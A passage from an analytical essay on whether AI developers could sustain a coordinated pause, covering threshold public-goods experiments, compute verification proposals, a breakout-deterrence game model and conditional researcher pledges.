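| 60 tokens | 44.7 | 36.8 |
| 80 tokens | 47.5 | 33.4 |

The gap grows from about 4 tokens with no threshold to about 14 at a threshold of 80. The published version of the study, *Cooperation and framing effects in provision point mechanisms* (Bougherara, Denant-Boèmont and Masclet, 2011), concludes that the gap is larger with a threshold than without one and grows as the threshold rises. In the working paper's regressions, only the increase at 80 is statistically significant. That test treats each player's 30 decisions as independent observations, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

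A threshold of 80 requires unanimity, so it corresponds to restraint that would end if any one party resumed development. The frames also differ most at this threshold, and because the same people played both, the gap can't come from one frame having more cooperative people. However, the averages hide a lot of variation between groups, since a group at this threshold should either hold at 80 or fall to zero, and the averages lie between the two.

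Bougherara and colleagues explain the pattern with two opposing effects of a threshold. The *focal-point effect* raises contributions, because a threshold gives everyone the same number to aim for. The *assurance effect* lowers them, because a small shortfall by someone else can waste everything a player gave. The assurance effect gets stronger as the threshold rises.

At a threshold of 80, a player who leaves in all 20 tokens receives 32 if the other three do the same and nothing if they don't. Taking them out guarantees 20. Leaving them in therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all three others do so is above 62.5%. If the others decide independently, each must be at least about 85% likely to leave all their tokens in.

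In the creating frame, contributions kept rising up to the highest threshold. In the maintaining frame, they peaked at a threshold of 60 and then fell, which the researchers take as a sign of a stronger assurance effect. But a contributor risks the same 20 tokens in both frames, so that effect alone can't explain why people were more cautious in the maintaining frame. The researchers suggest that players there felt they had more to lose, because the full pool was worth 32 to each of them at the start, while players in the creating frame started with 20. People tend to take fewer risks when the stakes are higher.

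### How regret could undo a good

Cartwright and colleagues offer another explanation, a theory of learning called *impulse balance*. It assumes that after each round, players notice which choice would have been better and shift toward it in the next. They respond to regret and don't try to predict what others will do.

In the five-player game, a contributor regrets 60 unless exactly two others contributed, because otherwise the contribution made no difference. A player who didn't contribute regrets 125 if exactly two others did, because one more contribution would have secured the good. If each player contributes with probability *p*, the chance that exactly two of the other four contribute is *t* = 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². A player's average regret is 125(1 − *p*)*t* for not contributing and 60*p*(1 − *t*) for contributing.

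The theory also assumes that people respond less to having done too much of an action than to having done too little. Earlier studies suggest that regret at having done too much, called "downward" regret, carries between about 0.25 and 1 times the weight of regret at having done too little. Players therefore discount their regret at having given in the creating frame, where the action is giving, and at having taken in the maintaining frame, where the action is taking.

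With a weight of 0.25, contributions rise in the creating frame whenever regret at not contributing is more than a quarter of regret at contributing, but in the maintaining frame they rise only when regret at not contributing is more than four times regret at contributing.

| Chance that each player contributes | Regret at not contributing | Regret at contributing | Creating frame | Maintaining frame |
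|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 5.7 | Contributions rise | Contributions fall |
| 32% | 24.2 | 13.8 | Contributions rise | Contributions fall |
| 50% | 23.4 | 18.8 | Contributions rise | Contributions fall |
| 72% | 8.3 | 33.0 | In balance | Contributions fall |
| 90% | 0.6 | 51.4 | Contributions fall | Contributions fall |

In the creating frame, contributions settle at 72%, where the group reaches the threshold about 87% of the time. They fall to zero only if they start below about 2%. In the maintaining frame, regret at not contributing would have to be four times as large as regret at contributing to stop the decline. The ratio peaks at only 1.76, when contributions are at about 32%, so contributions fall to zero.

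The theory also explains why the gap narrows when the good is more valuable. A player who fails to contribute at the critical moment loses more, so they have a stronger reason to contribute next time in either frame.

Its predictions were close for the creating frame but too low for the maintaining frame. With a weight of 0.5, Cartwright and colleagues predicted success rates in the creating frame of 63% for the less valuable good and 87% for the more valuable one, and observed 65% and 91%. In the maintaining frame they predicted 0% and 59%, but observed 42% and 79%. They suggest that people feel drawn to give but feel no similar pull to take, which would mean a weight of about 1 in the maintaining frame. That weight fits better, but they chose it after seeing the results, and a cooperative equilibrium for the less valuable good requires a weight slightly above 1.

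Choices from round to round showed a similar pattern. When exactly two others contributed and a player did not, the researchers estimated that the player had a 34% chance of contributing in the next round in the creating frame, but only 18% in the maintaining frame. Players who were already contributing were not significantly more likely to stop in one frame than in the other. The maintaining groups therefore seem to have struggled because players who stopped contributing were less likely to start again. If AI developers behaved the same way, having a way to get a company that has resumed development to stop again would be as important as discouraging the first resumption.

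### Contrary results

In *Further investigations of framing effects on cooperative choices*, Kotani, Managi and Tanaka (2008) used the original payoffs, groups of five and a threshold of three, but ran only ten rounds and shuffled the groups after each one. Their 80 students in Yokohama made the cooperative choice 38.6% of the time in the creating frame and 35.5% in the maintaining frame, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the choices were independent, groups would have reached the threshold in about 29% and 24% of rounds.

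The averages combine two opposite reactions. A separate test had sorted the students by how much they cared about other people's earnings. Those who cared mainly about their own earnings cooperated less in the maintaining frame than in the creating frame (27% against 38%), while those who also cared about others' earnings cooperated more (56% against 39%). The second group had only 19 members, so its result is uncertain. But Cartwright and colleagues also found that players' stated concern for the group or for fairness was more closely related to their contributions in the maintaining frame. Keeping a good may depend more on who the members are than creating one does.

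In *Framing effects in public goods* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues, 2011), people contributed more to avoid losing a good than to gain one when the threshold was high, and less when it was low. This is almost the reverse of what Bougherara and colleagues found. Players were in groups of three, with a threshold of one, two or three contributors, and each had a private cost of contributing. The researchers had expected the result at high thresholds from prospect theory, which holds that people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Their working paper, *Framing Effects in Public Goods* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues, 2008), points out that the effect could also go the other way, because a player who expects the others to fear losing the good may leave the contributing to them.

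Cartwright and colleagues think that these two experiments left no time to learn, because the players kept meeting strangers or facing new conditions. That could plausibly explain the small gap in Yokohama, since the original gap took five rounds to appear. It doesn't explain a reversal as well, because a lack of learning should produce no gap. A better explanation may be that Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues asked people to contribute in both frames, even to save the good, whereas in the other repeated experiments people maintained the good by not taking from it, which is closer to restraint.

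### A gap without any learning

Learning can't be the whole explanation, because a large gap also appeared among people who played only once. *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games* (Schuch, Nhim and Richter, 2025) studied 276 people in Cambodian villages, most of them farmers, in groups of three. Each person divided six banknotes between a private envelope and a group envelope. Half were told that everyone would receive six more notes if the group envelopes held at least nine of the 18 notes. The other half were told an equivalent rule, that everyone would receive the six notes unless the private envelopes held more than nine.

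About 80% of the people who heard the first version were in groups that succeeded, compared with 57% of those who heard the second. The average contribution was only slightly lower with the second version, at 2.9 notes rather than 3.4. But groups needed an average of three notes per member, so this modest drop took many of them below the threshold.

The villagers also guessed how much the other two members would give. With the first wording they expected 5.4 notes, and the others gave about 1.4 more. With the second they expected 7.0, and the others gave about 1.1 less. Someone who expects seven notes from the others needs to add only two, so people who heard the second wording had a reason to give less. The researchers suggest that the threat of a shared loss made people think others would feel more urgency. Developers could make the same mistake if each assumed that the danger was enough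 to restrain its rivals.

This result counts somewhat against impulse balance, at least as a full account, since the players had no earlier rounds to regret and divided their notes the same way under both wordings. The comparison is imperfect because everyone had just played another game with a positive wording, which may have made the second version harder to follow, as Schuch and colleagues acknowledge.

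People contribute less to maintaining a shared good than to creating one even when there is no threshold. In *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) used groups of four in which each token in the pool paid every member 0.4, however many tokens the pool held. Among 704 Americans who played one round online, people contributed 52% of their tokens when the task was framed as creating the good and 39% when it was framed as maintaining it.

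The researchers also asked each person how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. In the maintaining frame, fewer people were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and more were free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for people who had misunderstood the payoffs. This counts against conditional pledges, which work best among people who want to match what others do. If the result carries over, such people would be scarcer once restraint was in place than during the negotiations.

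### Applying the results to developers

None of these experiments had a group build a good and then try to keep that same good. Even when people played both frames, the experimenters supplied the full pool at the start of the maintaining rounds. Developers, by contrast, would be keeping a pause they had negotiated themselves. They might therefore keep to it more carefully, or they might have grown tired of it.

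The pool was also full again at the start of every round, whereas withdrawals carried over in the experiment on reversible investment. A group that destroyed its good in round four got it back in round five, so players could learn from a loss that affected only one round. Developers can learn in this way from escapes and other limited accidents, but not from a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again.

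Taking the money never put a player ahead of the others in later rounds, so the experiments had in effect no prize for resuming. They therefore provide little evidence about strategic temptation. Groups lost their goods even without that temptation, and developers would face it in addition to the same problems of trust and habit.

Other differences could make developers more reliable than the players. The players had little money at stake. The Cambodian villagers earned about $4.25 on average, a little over half a day's wage, and the students in Yokohama about $15. Companies and governments have more time and more advisers, so a change of wording may influence them less. The gap also narrowed in China when the good was worth more, and developers that take the danger seriously would value restraint very highly.

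Regret may work against restraint more strongly outside the laboratory. In the repeated games, players learned after every round whether the good had survived, so anyone whose choice had destroyed it could see the mistake. A developer that abstains sees customers and researchers leave for its rivals every month, but it can't see the accident that its restraint prevented. A developer that resumes sees the benefits quickly, while the harm may take years to appear. If developers learn from regret as these players seem to have done, most of what they can observe will push them towards resuming.

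## Detecting a secret resumption in time to answer it

Once donors have paid for a bridge, nobody has to keep checking that they contributed. A developer that abstains has no payment to hand over, so it has to show that no forbidden work is going on in any of its buildings, and a clean inspection in March doesn't show that it is still abstaining in April. The fourth premise, that everyone can see who has contributed, therefore holds for restraint only if somebody sets up a way of checking and keeps it running as long as the restraint lasts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on how well they can check one another.

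### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore calls computing power one of the most promising things to check.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty on this basis. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require its approval and monitoring for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start well below the present frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January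 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have a long time to find a small hidden cluster. The same cluster could finish a run of 10²² operations in a week or two, which is one reason the draft doesn't restrict smaller runs.

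Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can tell what its chips are being used for. Most proposals would let developers go on serving customers with existing models, which uses the same chips as training new ones. Inspectors can exploit the fact that chips answering users' questions exchange fairly little data with the outside, whereas chips training a model together must keep sharing large updates. If a rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at a byte each, would take about 28 hours. However, engineers have already trained models with much less communication than usual, and nobody has measured how much a traffic limit would slow secret training at the frontier. Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves the racks, then rerun a random sample of the work and check that the outputs match. *A system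 overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that checking only totals, such as the share of computing power that goes to training, would be enough against a determined cheat.

Training runs spread over separate sites are less of a worry for now. The largest successful one reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could use that many in secret.

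### Research and hidden chips

Algorithmic research is much harder to see, because a better training method may fit in a few pages. The MIRI draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would undermine its limits on training. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will fall below the monitored level of 10²² in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

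They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could look for it by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and using ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. The inspections are ingenious, but they would catch the research only when somebody uses the result in a monitored place. Monitoring human experts will also become less effective as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

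AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments would check compliance by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, tracing existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and moving them all to data centres that each side's auditors could enter. Some of the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

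*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the plan would address hidden research partly by requiring all frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Covert projects would also get these methods, but under the plan they are expected to be short of chips.

The planners estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The estimate is shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. A commenter on the post quotes the plan's figures for a Chinese effort that began hiding chips a year before the deal. Such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without giving the United States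 unambiguous evidence.

A small share of the world's chips can still be a large number of chips. If 1.5 million H100s could work together at half speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in a day or two. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The estimate of a decade therefore depends less on the 1.5% than on how much computing power the last steps to superintelligence need. One of Plan A's authors also thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had already automated much of AI research.

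### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to accept outside evaluation without a treaty. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

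Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff now had access like an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

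These evaluators assess risks in companies that are still training models. They were not sent to verify a pause, but someone with an employee's access would be well placed to notice a large forbidden run. Their presence also reduces the hidden head starts that make pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the companies invited them, and a company planning to resume in secret could narrow their access first. A sudden loss of access would at least be a warning, provided the other developers had agreed beforehand to treat it as one.

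### Breakout time

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to respond. The *response window* is the time a complying party has to detect and answer a secret resumption before it becomes decisive. Gan, whose two-country model was discussed earlier, quotes a 1989 American assessment of nuclear arms control that separated three tasks, each of which takes up part of this window: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and taking countermeasures in time.

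The 2015 Iran nuclear deal built such a margin into its limits, which were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, a period known as breakout time. An AI agreement could set its ceiling in the same way. Negotiators would estimate how long a capable team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, then lower the ceiling until that time was long enough.

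This calculation is harder for AI than for uranium. Having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half, but a strong AI model helps its owner build the next one. A ceiling at 80% of the dangerous level may therefore leave much less than a fifth of the original time. Supporters of the idea suggest aiming for two to three years, so that about one year would remain even if the estimate were badly wrong. They would accept destroying the weights of the strongest existing models to get that much time.

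Negotiators can also lengthen the breakout time by cutting the number of chips, since a cheater with fewer chips advances more slowly. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their draft may leave the breakout time too short because it lets existing chips keep running. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker version to preserve today's uses of AI and to make the agreement easier to accept.

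A long breakout time doesn't stop a party from leaving openly. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan calculates how good the monitoring has to be, using the payoffs from the earlier example: a country gets 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for staying paused while its rival breaks out.

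Gan derives these values from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A successful breakout carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

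While a country is cheating, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If it is caught in time, the other country restarts, and the cheating country gets a payoff of only 1.0, the same as in an open race.

A country that cheats therefore gambles between 3.2 and 1.0, when it could have 2.5 by complying. Getting away with it is worth 2.2 more than being caught, and complying is worth 1.5 more than being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting away with it is at most 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. Monitoring must therefore satisfy

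*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

With a window of 12 months, a rate of 0.0319 findings a month is enough. A cheat would face about a 3% risk of discovery each month, and the average wait for a finding would be 31 months.

The countries also have to be willing to accept monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces this gain by 27*m*, where *m* is the monthly rate of findings. Above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month, each country would rather race.

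An agreement is possible only if the countries will pay for as much monitoring as is needed. The two amounts are equal at a critical window of *w* = 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterrence may still be technically possible, but it costs more than restraint is worth.

### Why the time runs out

At the start of the pause, the weaker country is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader had stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because 81% of the weaker country's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

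The pause stops both countries' capability research but not the growth of their computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. Because returns to research diminish, research capacity doubles only once a year. A country that breaks out later still starts from the same level of AI but has more computing power, so it closes the same gap in less time.

The last column of the table, derived from Gan's numbers, gives the chance of catching a breakout in time if each country spends its entire gain from restraint on monitoring.

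| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Each country's payoff after paying for them | Best affordable chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | 27% |

Deterrence always requires a 32% chance of detecting a secret resumption in time, but monitors have less and less time to detect one. Restraint can be supported only until month 18.9, a little over halfway through the planned 36 months. By month 24, restraint is worth only 0.70 to each country after it pays for monitoring, while racing is worth 1.0.

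By then, nothing visible has changed, since both countries have complied and the leader is exactly as far ahead as before. An inspection standard that was adequate at the start can also fail without anyone relaxing it. Suppose the countries promise to detect any breakout within a year, and the weaker one begins cheating in month 12. If inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the weaker country had already caught up 8.61 months after it began cheating.

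This problem is worse under Plan A, which deliberately adds computing power while holding back software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day, and inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation would be too late.

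The plan would let each country disable the other's computing power if the other cheated. American data centres would stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving permission signals from the other. A country that detected cheating could destroy the other's nearby data centres and stop sending the signals.

Forethought's strongest doubt is whether anyone would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would do the same to China's, and both economies would immediately suffer enormous losses, so China might prefer to race. In Gan's example, by contrast, the betrayed country gains by carrying out its threat to restart.

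It would be safer to stop adding computing power. In Gan's model, the window would then stop shrinking. Forethought leans towards banning new computing power at first and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. But software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought also thinks that growth through software is probably harder to keep safe.

### Cheaper monitoring, safer pauses and closer rivals

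Gan varies the assumptions one at a time, with these results for a 36-month pause:

| Change to the example | Critical window (months) | Last month in which restraint is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| The weaker country has as much computing power, but is still six months behind | 6.89 | Never |
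| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | Never |

If monitoring cost half as much, restraint would last almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never begin the pause. A slow response also shortens restraint. The last month in which restraint can be supported falls from 18.9 to 14.8 if the betrayed country needs one month to restart its own programme after a finding, and to 10.9 if it needs two.

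Matched safety research means that the weaker country does as much as the leader and lets inspectors confirm it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6. This small increase makes cheating less tempting and each country willing to pay for more monitoring, which gives the agreement more than six extra months. Extra inspections for the safety programme would reduce the benefit, but would eliminate it only if they raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

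A near equal is harder to deter because it has less ground to make up. A country with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than either country will pay. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin.

The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so they resemble the near equals more than the main example. An agreement among them alone would need frequent, cheap inspection, and might well get it, because one government can send inspectors to all of them and fine any that cheat. Neither country in Gan's game can do that to the other.

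### Deterred, but not prevented

A 32% chance of detection sounds easy to achieve, which is in one sense good news for supporters of a treaty. Critics' point that inspectors would miss many violations doesn't show that an agreement would fail, because discovery only has to seem likely enough to a potential violator that cheating isn't worth the risk.

But the same figure means that a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement would be safe only as long as every government calculated correctly, using payoffs similar to Gan's. A leader who attempted a breakout after overestimating its benefits or underestimating the inspectors would probably succeed.

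Reducing the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take ln(10)/12 (0.19) findings a month. At Gan's price, that would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from restraint. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before the countries would pay for it.

Monitoring that deters cheating may still do little to reassure other countries. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is already cheating, and that inspectors would have a 32% chance of detecting this within the year. If they find nothing that year, the country should lower its estimate only to about 7%. A bridge-builder can learn far more by looking in the collector's box.

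Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, even after the countries have agreed to the monitoring and paid for it. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by pausing if it detects the cheating in time, and 0.6 if it doesn't. If it cheats too, it gets 1.0 for certain. Good monitoring makes restraint possible between countries that expect each other to comply, but it can't create that expectation. The villagers stayed home because they lacked the same kind of assurance.

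### How far to trust the dates

The dates are much less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Gan states that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. Small changes to such values can greatly alter the result. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 50% chance of detection and the critical window would be about 12.5 months, so the countries would have too little time even on the first day.

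Different risk figures change when restraint is supportable. The scenario behind the simulation is far more dangerous than the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and about 2% under a 36-month pause. With those risks, a betrayed leader would at first rather stay paused than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and restraint is supportable only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in the unpaced scenario is 25% instead of 75%, restraint is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

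Gan also assumes that a country gains its prize as soon as it overtakes the frozen leader. In the simulation, a weaker country that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first because its research is much faster once it resumes. This holds even if the leader waits out all 36 months before restarting. If reaching that stage first is what counts, the breakout in the main example isn't decisive and the countries have less to fear. A government might still value a temporary lead that it could use against a rival's weapons or networks.

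The game leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder. Suppose each of two honest countries had a 1% chance a month of being wrongly accused. The chance of at least one false accusation within 19 months would be about 32%, the same as the chance of detecting a real resumption that deterrence requires. If each accusation led the other side to restart, false accusations alone would often end the pause.

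### When inspection gives secrets away

Gan's 27*m* includes only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Gan cites, that the openness needed to prove compliance is a larger obstacle because it can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn where it is vulnerable, what the military uses it for and how the permitted models work.

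Gan's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much harm from exposed secrets an agreement could bear. At the start of the pause, restraint is supportable only if the price of monitoring is at most 47. If that harm grew in proportion to the amount of monitoring and added more than about 74% to the price, the two countries would never begin the pause.

One reply is that there are few secrets left to protect. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Companies already record most of this, so inspectors could start without new technology. They could examine the jobs that use the most computing power and limit how long AI agents work on their own, which would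 expose much of the hidden research.

Choussat and Khoja argue that the scheme would leak little that states can't already steal. Staff move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a determined government can bribe insiders or break into networks. They compare the scheme to the inspections in which Americans and Russians visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand.

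The comparison is weaker than it looks, because counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one, while reading an AI company's code might teach them how to build better AI. Theft is also slower than inspection with full access, and it reveals less. In Gan's model, halving the speed at which the weaker country absorbs the leader's methods lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Inspection that sped up the copying would shorten the catch-up time, and with it the response window that inspection was supposed to protect. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft but accept them because they think racing is worse.

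Equipment that reports only whether a data centre has broken the rules would avoid much of this, but Choussat and Khoja concede that such tools aren't yet robust against a government trying to fool them. The problem is easier to solve for companies within one country. METR's staff can read Anthropic's internal records without working for any of its competitors, whereas the United States and China would first have to find inspectors both trusted.

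## Where threshold pledges help: starting and renewing restraint

Developers that want to hold back have to agree when to start, and they may agree to stop for a fixed number of months. Somebody also has to pay for the equipment that inspectors will use. These parts of restraint come closer to the provision-point model than open-ended abstention does:

| Part of restraint | Is the contribution made once? | Is the threshold known and fixed? | Does a contributor at the threshold lose by withdrawing? | Can everyone see who contributed? |
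|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to begin together | Yes | Yes, if the pledge states it | Yes, because the pause doesn't start | Yes, if signatures are public |
| A pause of fixed length | Nearly | Roughly, if the pause is short | Increasingly, as the end approaches | Only with inspection |
| Building verification tools | Yes, apart from upkeep | Roughly, once engineers have a budget | Yes, if nobody else makes up the money | Yes |

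### Signing before anyone stops

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow. A conditional pledge removes the fear of acting alone, as the mayor's announcement did for the villagers.

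The pledge should specify which developers must sign as well as how many. Suppose a pause starts once any three of five developers sign. They decide one after another in a known order, and they can't withdraw a signature. The first developer declines because it expects three of the remaining four to sign. The second declines because it expects all three of the others to sign. Those three then do, since each knows that the pause can't start without it. If the two that declined are the leading developers, the pause achieves nothing.

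If the pledge instead takes effect only when developers A, B and C have all signed, none of them can leave the signing to somebody else. Signing can't make any of them worse off, provided the others keep their promise. But the pledge doesn't reduce what each could gain by resuming development later.

Anthropic has made a vague conditional offer. In an essay on AI that builds its own successors, quoted by Felstead, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and their compliance could be verified. It added that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Until developers settle those points, nobody can tell when the offer would require Anthropic to slow down or pause.

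### Paying for verification tools

Verification equipment is the part of restraint that most resembles a bridge. Half the money might buy very little, since a device that a determined government can fool doesn't reassure its rivals. Rodriguez and Cox estimated that the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars. Suppose it costs $3 billion, and five governments and companies each value it at $1 billion. If each pays $600 million, a contributor that withdraws saves that amount but loses equipment worth $1 billion to it. A collector could offer refunds if contributions fall short, as for Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight.

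One rich government could also pay for all the equipment. The equipment would then be a best-shot good, with a threshold of one contributor, and the main risk would be that each government waited for another to pay. But China would have reason to distrust a device that the United States had designed alone. Joint funding would let both sides examine the design from the start, so it would be worthwhile even if nobody needed the money.

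If the first pause failed, the research behind a working device would still be useful for the next attempt. But no one would have to use the device, and monitoring would cost money for as long as restraint lasted.

### A pledge for researchers

Under a 2026 proposal, individual researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, rather than the companies themselves, would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers made the same pledge. The proposer was inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed to halt work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

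The number of months and the number of signatures are both undecided. Researchers would first answer a survey about what conditions would persuade them to act. Signatories could later take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research.

A website would publish the number of signatories at each company but hide the companies' names, as in "Org. A: 27, Org B: 98". This would protect signatories while showing how close the pledge was to taking effect. Researchers could revoke their pledge if their circumstances changed, and would have to if they left the company. The organisers would need to check that signatories worked where they said, and the proposer knows of no way to authenticate a work email address without some risk of exposing its owner.

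The pledge fits the model well until it takes effect. Everyone knows the threshold, and a researcher loses nothing by signing before enough others have. But signatures are promises, and some people will back out when the time comes. Suppose a walk-out needs 300 people and each signatory has an independent 10% chance of staying at work. A trigger of 300 signatures would produce about 270 people on average, whereas a trigger of 350 would give a more than 99% chance of at least 300. Even that margin might not be enough if one threat of dismissal frightened many signatories at once.

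Hiding the companies' names also conceals how many researchers the leading company would lose. If three companies had 27, 98 and 125 signatories, the leading company could lose 125 people or only 27. The organisers could require a minimum number of signatories at each leading company and check that it was met without publishing which company had which total.

Walking out would be much harder on some researchers than others. Many at American companies are on work visas, and those who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

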